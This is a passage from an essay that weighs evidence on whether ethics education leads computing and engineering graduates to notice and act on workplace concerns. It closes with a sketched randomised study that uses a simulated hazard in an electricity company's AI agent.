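At Harvard, 85 per cent of students said a guest lecture on ethics had increased their interest in the moral issues they discussed. The evidence from the 16 students on Cech and Finelli's PubWRIT course is also self-reported.

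Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues (2025) used much larger samples in *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index*. They recruited Americans with a computing education through a paid survey website, and 474 people in the first round and 464 in the second passed the attention checks. The average age was 29, more than half were undergraduates, and 62 per cent said they had completed a course on computing ethics or professionalism. Participants rated statements on a scale from 1 to 6.

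The people who had taken a course scored higher on two kinds of agency. One was personal effectiveness, such as believing they could voice their views on ethical issues in a project. The other was the belief that workplaces respond when employees raise concerns. Padiyath and colleagues report standardised coefficients of 0.30 and 0.27, or about 0.7 and 0.6 of a point on the six-point scale. Course-takers valued ethics training slightly more than others did, but did not clearly value the views of marginalised groups more.

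They also believed more strongly in technical fixes, scoring about 0.4 of a point higher on a scale that included statements such as "Biases in datasets can always be corrected with the right techniques." In the graduate's situation, an engineer who thinks every fault can be patched may be too easily satisfied when her team leader promises to fix the map after launch. The higher faith in workplaces may encourage people to speak up, but many of the software workers whom Olson and colleagues surveyed did not feel that their employer valued their opinions.

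A tendency to agree with everything, including the question about having taken a course, can't fully explain the result, because people with that tendency would also have valued technical training more highly, and course-takers did not. The bigger problem is that nobody assigned people to courses, so confident students may have chosen ethics courses, or degrees that require them. The question was also crude and did not distinguish a semester taught by a philosopher from a few lectures on copyright. A smaller problem is that the paper describes putting the question to the second sample, of 464 people, but the analysis covers 472.

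Padiyath and colleagues also asked people with work experience whether they had encountered an ethical concern and whether they had acted on it. In an analysis of 278 people, those who valued ethics training and marginalised groups' views were somewhat more likely to have noticed a concern. Those who scored higher on either kind of agency were more likely to have acted, in an analysis of 132 people.

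These links are weak, though. The researchers set a stricter threshold for significance than usual because they ran several tests, and a rough calculation suggests that the two links with noticing would not meet it. "Acting" also covered anything from telling a colleague about the problem to telling people outside the company.

More importantly, the paper compares noticing and acting with scores on the index, not with whether someone had taken a course. Even if courses raise agency and agency leads to action, the combined strength of the two links would be about 0.3 × 0.16, or 0.05, on a scale where 1 is a perfect relationship. And acting could raise agency instead of the reverse, since someone who has raised a concern and got a decent hearing will probably feel more effective afterwards.

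Attitudes can also get worse during a degree. Cech's study found that engineering students' concern for public welfare fell during their degrees and did not recover after they started work, according to *Are tomorrow's engineers ready to face AI's ethical challenges?*, an article in The Conversation that Cech co-wrote. The same article describes interviews with more than 60 master's students in electrical engineering and computer science. Most saw dangers in AI, but many said they were not equipped to respond to an unethical situation. One asked the interviewer, "Do YOU know who I'm supposed to go to?" A student like that needs the name and phone number of someone to contact rather than a stronger attitude.

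### Stated intentions

Asking people what they would do in a particular situation is a harder test, because they have to give something up, if only hypothetically. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill ran such a test in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), which is the basis for the earlier warning that learning a code's wording won't help a student much. They randomly divided 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers into two groups and asked everyone to imagine having just joined a company as lead developer. One group heard only that the company had strong ethical standards, while the other heard that it followed the ACM code and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Both groups then chose between two actions, or said they were unsure, in each of 11 situations.

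The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11, for students or for professionals. This was still true when the researchers left out students who had barely looked at the code.

The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect from codes. With about 50 professionals in each group, it would usually miss a difference smaller than about 25 percentage points. In the situation about a responsibility to report, 71 per cent of the professionals who saw the code chose the first of the two actions, against 59 per cent of the others. The students' figures were 79 and 68 per cent. These gaps could easily be due to chance, but a real effect of that size would still matter. Several earlier experiments in other fields found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, while others found no effect. Reading a code for a few minutes is also a much weaker treatment than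 a course.

One of the 11 situations resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's software cheated pollution tests. McNamara and colleagues note that engineers there had raised objections with management but had not gone to the authorities. Nineteen of the 63 students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none of them had been willing to write the cheating software. Twelve of the other 44 students had been willing. So had 42 of the 105 professionals, only one of whom mentioned the scandal.

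This is weak evidence for teaching real cases. Students were not randomly assigned to know the story, and those who follow such news may care more to begin with. It is also easier to recognise a scandal from the newspapers than a danger that has never made the news, so a student who would refuse to build another Volkswagen cheat might still approve the distributor's old map.

*Does Public Welfare Responsibility Training in Engineering Education Shape Engineering Professionals' Reasoning* (Cech and Finelli, 2022) surveyed 120 engineers employed in the United States, recruited through an online work platform. On average, they had finished their highest degree nine years earlier. Each imagined discovering that their boss was falsifying data and that nobody else knew. The data concerned either sexual harassment in the team or a new phone camera's toxic materials, performance on different skin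 tones, or accessibility to disabled people. Participants then rated four statements from 1 to 5.

Engineers who remembered training in ethical responsibilities were less likely, by one point, to call the problem irrelevant to their work. The differences were similar for training in public welfare (0.9 points) and in the social consequences of design (0.8 points). These differences are large, and they fit the idea that training widens what people see as their job.

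The results on reporting are much weaker. The trained engineers tended to be less likely to say that reporting was outside their comfort zone, or that colleagues would respect them less for it. But none of the six comparisons on these two questions was statistically significant, and training in ethical responsibilities, which did best on relevance, had almost no link with either. The paper's abstract mentions greater comfort with reporting but not how uncertain that finding is.

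The type of wrongdoing made more difference than the training. Engineers who read about harassment were about one point more likely to find reporting uncomfortable than those who read about toxic materials, while the largest difference associated with training was half a point. Perhaps engineers find it easier to report a physical danger than a colleague's behaviour, which would be mildly encouraging for applied AI graduates.

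The engineers had to recall training from years before, and only about 23 of the 120 remembered any in public welfare. The survey also had no direct question about what they would do, and a person who is very uncomfortable about reporting may still report.

In *A Meta-Analysis of Ethics Instruction Effectiveness in the Sciences* (2009), Antes, Murphy and colleagues pooled 26 evaluations of ethics teaching for scientists and found a modest benefit overall. Programmes built on cases and practice did better. Separate seminars also did better than teaching embedded in other courses, although many people who write about AI ethics prefer embedding. But universities had not chosen the formats at random, and a separate seminar may attract a more committed teacher. A later review of 66 studies by Watts and colleagues (2017) found that newer programmes had improved. The size of the benefit in the 2009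 review depended on what the evaluators measured, so an average across studies is weak evidence about conduct at work.

People may not act on their intentions, even when they are sincere. Abdalla and colleagues describe what psychologists call ethical fading, in which a person stops seeing the moral side of a decision. Euphemisms and small steps contribute to it. An engineer who would never agree to run the agent unprotected for a year may agree to two weeks, and then two more. A questionnaire about a single decision will not detect this.

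### Recalled conduct

The figures most often quoted in favour of training come from Cech and Finelli's survey of more than 500 working engineers. The Conversation reports that engineers with formal training in ethics and public welfare were 30 per cent more likely than others to have noticed an ethical issue at work, and 52 per cent more likely to have taken action.

*Learning to prioritize the public good* (2024) describes its sample as representative of practising engineers in the United States, so it is much better than the earlier survey for judging how common training is. In the University of Michigan interview, Cech said that only about a third of engineers had received such training as undergraduates, and nearly a third had never received any, even at work or from a professional society.

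#### How large the difference is

A 52 per cent increase sounds like half the workforce changing its behaviour. The real size depends on how many people act without training, and The Conversation does not give that figure. It also leaves unclear whether the 52 per cent compares rates or odds. The odds are the number who act divided by the number who don't, and statistical models often produce comparisons of odds, which journalists and researchers alike tend to describe as "more likely". The distinction matters more as the starting rate rises:

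| Untrained engineers who act | Trained engineers who act, if 52% compares rates | Trained engineers who act, if 52% compares odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15.2% | 14.4% |
| 30% | 45.6% | 39.4% |
| 50% | 76.0% | 60.3% |

If 10 in every 100 untrained engineers have acted on a concern, training would add four or five per 100. A university would therefore have to train about 20 students for one more to act, so a class of 60 would produce three. The training may still be well worth giving if one of those three prevents a blackout, but it is unlikely to transform the profession.

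Part of the difference may come from noticing more concerns rather than from greater courage. Suppose 250 of 1,000 untrained engineers notice a concern and 100 act. If both percentages compare rates among all engineers, 325 of 1,000 trained engineers would notice a concern and 152 would act. The share who act among those who notice would rise only from 40 to 47 per cent. If that share had stayed at 40 per cent, 130 trained engineers would have acted, so noticing alone would explain 30 of the 52 additional engineers who act. A course that taught students to find hazards, but not how to raise them with managers, might achieve much of the increase.

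#### Why it does not prove that training works

The survey compared people who said they had received training with people who said they had not. Such a comparison can show a difference for at least three reasons even when training has no effect.

The trained engineers may have differed from the others before their training. A student who already worries about the public is more likely to choose an ethics elective, and would have been more likely to speak up even without it. Cech and Finelli suspected something similar about their own PubWRIT students. The researchers can adjust for differences they measured, but a mid-career survey can't measure how much respondents worried about the public at 18.

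Differences in memory could also produce the result. Suppose 1,000 engineers took the same ethics class, which had no effect, and 100 of them later acted on a concern. Acting made some of them think back to the class, so 44 per cent of them remember it, compared with 33 per cent of the 900 who never acted. The survey would then record 341 "trained" engineers, of whom 44 (12.9 per cent) acted, and 659 "untrained" ones, of whom 56 (8.5 per cent) acted. Engineers who remember the class would appear 52 per cent more likely to act, so an 11-point gap in recall is enough to produce the whole effect.

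People who want to look responsible may say that they were trained, noticed a problem and did something about it. Even a small group of such people would create a correlation among the three answers.

Training at work and in professional societies had comparatively little connection with engineers' understanding or conduct, which is good evidence against other explanations of the university result. If engineers were only trying to look good, or if taking action reminded them of training in general, we would expect the same pattern for all three kinds of training. Self-selection also doesn't explain the result for professional societies well, since engineers who attend a society's ethics training have presumably chosen to. So the survey is consistent with a real effect of university teaching. But workplace courses may just be bad. Cech points out in the interview that companies have reasons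 not to train their engineers to question the work, and the failure of a workplace course on avoiding lawsuits wouldn't show that a good university course works.

#### What taught students do when they look for a job

Choosing an employer is one of the first times a student's values can cost her money. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computing students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States, and based their main results on the 90 who were in their final year or had just graduated. All respondents came from universities that taught some AI ethics.

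Of six named considerations in choosing a job, respondents ranked pay highest, with an average rank of 2.31, and ethical concerns lowest, at 5.01. Among those who had applied to a company connected with something that worried them, only 55 per cent said that learning about the connection made them less likely to apply there. Many of the others said that somebody else would do the work anyway, that every large company has the same problem, or that they couldn't afford to be choosy. One respondent wrote that they would take an internship "from Satan" to avoid becoming homeless.

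The teaching cannot fairly be blamed for all of this, because the study has no group of untaught students, who might have ranked ethics even lower. The study is also small, and people who answer a survey without payment may not be typical. Choosing a job is different from reporting a fault, so the graduate might well have joined the distributor for the salary and still have written her note in December.

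The researchers read syllabuses from the universities with the six largest groups of respondents, and only one explicitly treated students as people with responsibilities in their future jobs. Students also thought their peers cared less than they did. On companies that violate privacy, 22 per cent felt strong concern themselves but expected only 1 per cent of people in their field to feel the same. Students who believe they are the only ones worried have an extra reason to stay quiet, and a lecturer could correct that belief in five minutes with an anonymous poll.

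### Observed conduct

The best evidence that teaching affects conduct comes from finance. *Can Ethics Be Taught?* (Kowaleski, Sutherland and Vetter, 2020) examined an American qualifying exam for investment advisers that, from 2010, gave less weight to rules and ethics and more to technical material. The study compared advisers who had passed the two versions and worked for the same employer in the same place and year. Those who had passed the version with more ethics were about a quarter less likely to commit misconduct, and were more likely to leave firms going through a scandal.

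This study avoids the worst problems of the engineering survey. The researchers used records, so advisers didn't have to remember their training or describe their own behaviour. Few people would have timed their qualification around the ethics questions. The two groups could still have differed in some other way, since one had entered the industry earlier. Records also only include misconduct that somebody noticed.

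The result applies only partly to AI. Advisers learned not to cheat their own clients, often by following a rule they could look up. An AI graduate raising a concern has done nothing wrong herself, has no rule to cite, and needs to persuade someone else to stop. Leaving a firm in trouble also differs from speaking up, because an engineer who resigns quietly takes her knowledge of the fault with her. The study does suggest that what an exam covers can matter years later, so universities that leave ethics out of graded work might reconsider.

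In *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) had about 400 AI engineers write programs to predict people's skill at mathematics. The researchers randomly varied the training data, incentives and guidance that the engineers received, including simple reminders about bias, and then compared the programs' predictions with people's actual skill. Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions.

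The researchers examined the code rather than relying on engineers' accounts of it, so the experiment measured actual behaviour in a task close to the work applied AI graduates do. It also shows a limit of awareness, because an engineer who understands bias may still have only poor data to work with. But the experiment tested a reminder given just before a task rather than a course, and the engineers had no boss to contradict. Building a system well is also a different skill from getting an organisation to delay one.

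The studies that come closest to observing people speak up to a superior are in medicine, where a randomised trial with 71 anaesthetists found no clear benefit from a workshop.

### A study that could settle more of the question

A better study would randomly assign students to training and then observe what they did. How many students it needs depends on how large an effect it is looking for. Suppose that 20 per cent of untrained people act on a concern and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 30 per cent. By the usual standards, they accept a 5 per cent risk of a false positive and want an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

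n = 7.85 × [0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7] / (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290.

The 7.85 comes from the two standards, the bracket measures how much the outcomes vary by chance, and the denominator is the square of the difference. Halving the difference would therefore roughly quadruple the number of people needed.

Those 290 people all have to encounter a concern, though. If the researchers follow graduates into ordinary jobs and only one in four encounters one, they need about 1,160 people in each group. One in four is a guess. Over a quarter of the engineers in the American survey had encountered a concerning situation, but in an interview study that Cech and Finelli cite, nearly three-quarters had witnessed or been involved in an ethical dilemma at some point in their careers. The share depends heavily on how the question is worded and how long people have worked.

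#### Why the researchers can't compare only the people who noticed

The figure of 1,160 assumes that the researchers will pick out the people who met a concern in each group and compare how many acted. This would spoil the study, because training may change who notices one. An example with 1,000 people in each group shows how:

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a serious concern | 200 | 200 |
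| Act on it | 80 | 100 |
| Notice only a minor concern | 0 | 100 |
| Act on it | 0 | 10 |
| Share of noticers who act | 40% | 37% |

The training raised the share of people who acted on a serious concern from 40 to 50 per cent. But it also taught people to notice minor problems, which they sensibly left alone, so the comparison, which counts minor and serious concerns together, makes the training look slightly harmful. With other numbers, the same mistake could make useless training look effective.

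The researchers can avoid this by counting everyone they assigned, whether or not they noticed anything. They would then be looking for a rise from 5 to 7.5 per cent of the whole group, and the formula gives about 1,470 people in each group. If three in ten stopped answering emails after graduation, the researchers would have to start with about 2,100 in each. At PubWRIT's enrolment of 16 students, filling one group would take 130 years.

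#### A planted hazard

In a simulated project, the researchers can make sure everyone meets the same hazard, so about 580 people would be enough, half of them trained. The following design, which is only a sketch, uses the distributor's agent as the test.

Final-year students from several universities sign up for a study of how new graduates work on deployment projects. Half receive the ten hours of training, and the other half receive ten hours on an equally respectable topic, such as project planning. If universities assign whole classes instead of individuals, the study will need more students, because classmates share a teacher and tend to behave alike. With classes of 30 and a fairly weak correlation between classmates (0.02), each group needs about 460 students instead of 290.

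Six months later, each student does a paid day of work for a fictional electricity company. They receive a folder containing the agent's test logs, a diagram of the system and a staff handbook, and nobody mentions safety. A careful reader can find that the agent and the command checker use the same map, and that the map can be ten minutes old. A second version of the folder contains an oddity that looks just as alarming but is harmless, because a separate sensor would block the switch.

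An actor plays the team leader. If the student raises the problem, he says that the supplier has tested the agent and that the launch can't move. The handbook says who runs network operations and how to reach her. The researchers record whether the student:

- wrote the hazard down anywhere;
- told the team leader what could happen, in words that he could not mistake for a remark about tidiness;
- asked for a particular change;
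- contacted the head of operations after he refused.

People who don't know which students had the training should score the notes and recordings. The researchers should decide beforehand which of the four results is the main one, because otherwise they could easily pick whichever looked best. It should probably be the last, because existing studies provide the least evidence on it.

The harmless version matters as much as the dangerous one because it shows whether training also raises false alarms. If reports of the real hazard rose from 20 to 30 per cent and false alarms rose by the same amount, students would have learned to report more often but not to judge when a report is warranted. Testing for that needs extra participants, or a second day's work with the other folder. A third group, taught only to find hazards, would show whether the hours on speaking up add anything, as in the hygiene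 experiment with anaesthesia teams. This would need another 290 people.

Students who guess the purpose of the study will speak up to please the researchers. The advertisement therefore can't fully explain the purpose, and an ethics committee would have to approve the omission and check that students learn the truth afterwards. The six-month gap helps, because fewer students will connect the day's work with the earlier course. It also lets the researchers test whether the effect fades, as the confidence of Horton's students did.

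As in the hospital simulations, nobody's career is at stake. The researchers could offer a $100 bonus for finishing on time, and have the team leader say that a delay will lose it. That would give participants a reason to stay silent, but a weaker one than the risk of losing a visa or a reference, so the study would still tend to overestimate how many people speak up at work. This bias would affect the comparison between groups less than the rates themselves, provided the training doesn't work only when the stakes are low.

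The study would be expensive, since one actor seeing four students a day would need 145 working days to see 580. Several universities could share the work, and a pilot with 40 students would at least show whether the hazard was so obvious that everyone found it or so obscure that nobody did.

Once the students have jobs, the researchers could survey the same two groups every year. The answers would still depend on memory and on the wish to look good. But the researchers would have assigned the training at random and kept their own record of who attended, so the difference between the groups could not be explained by students who already cared more choosing the training.
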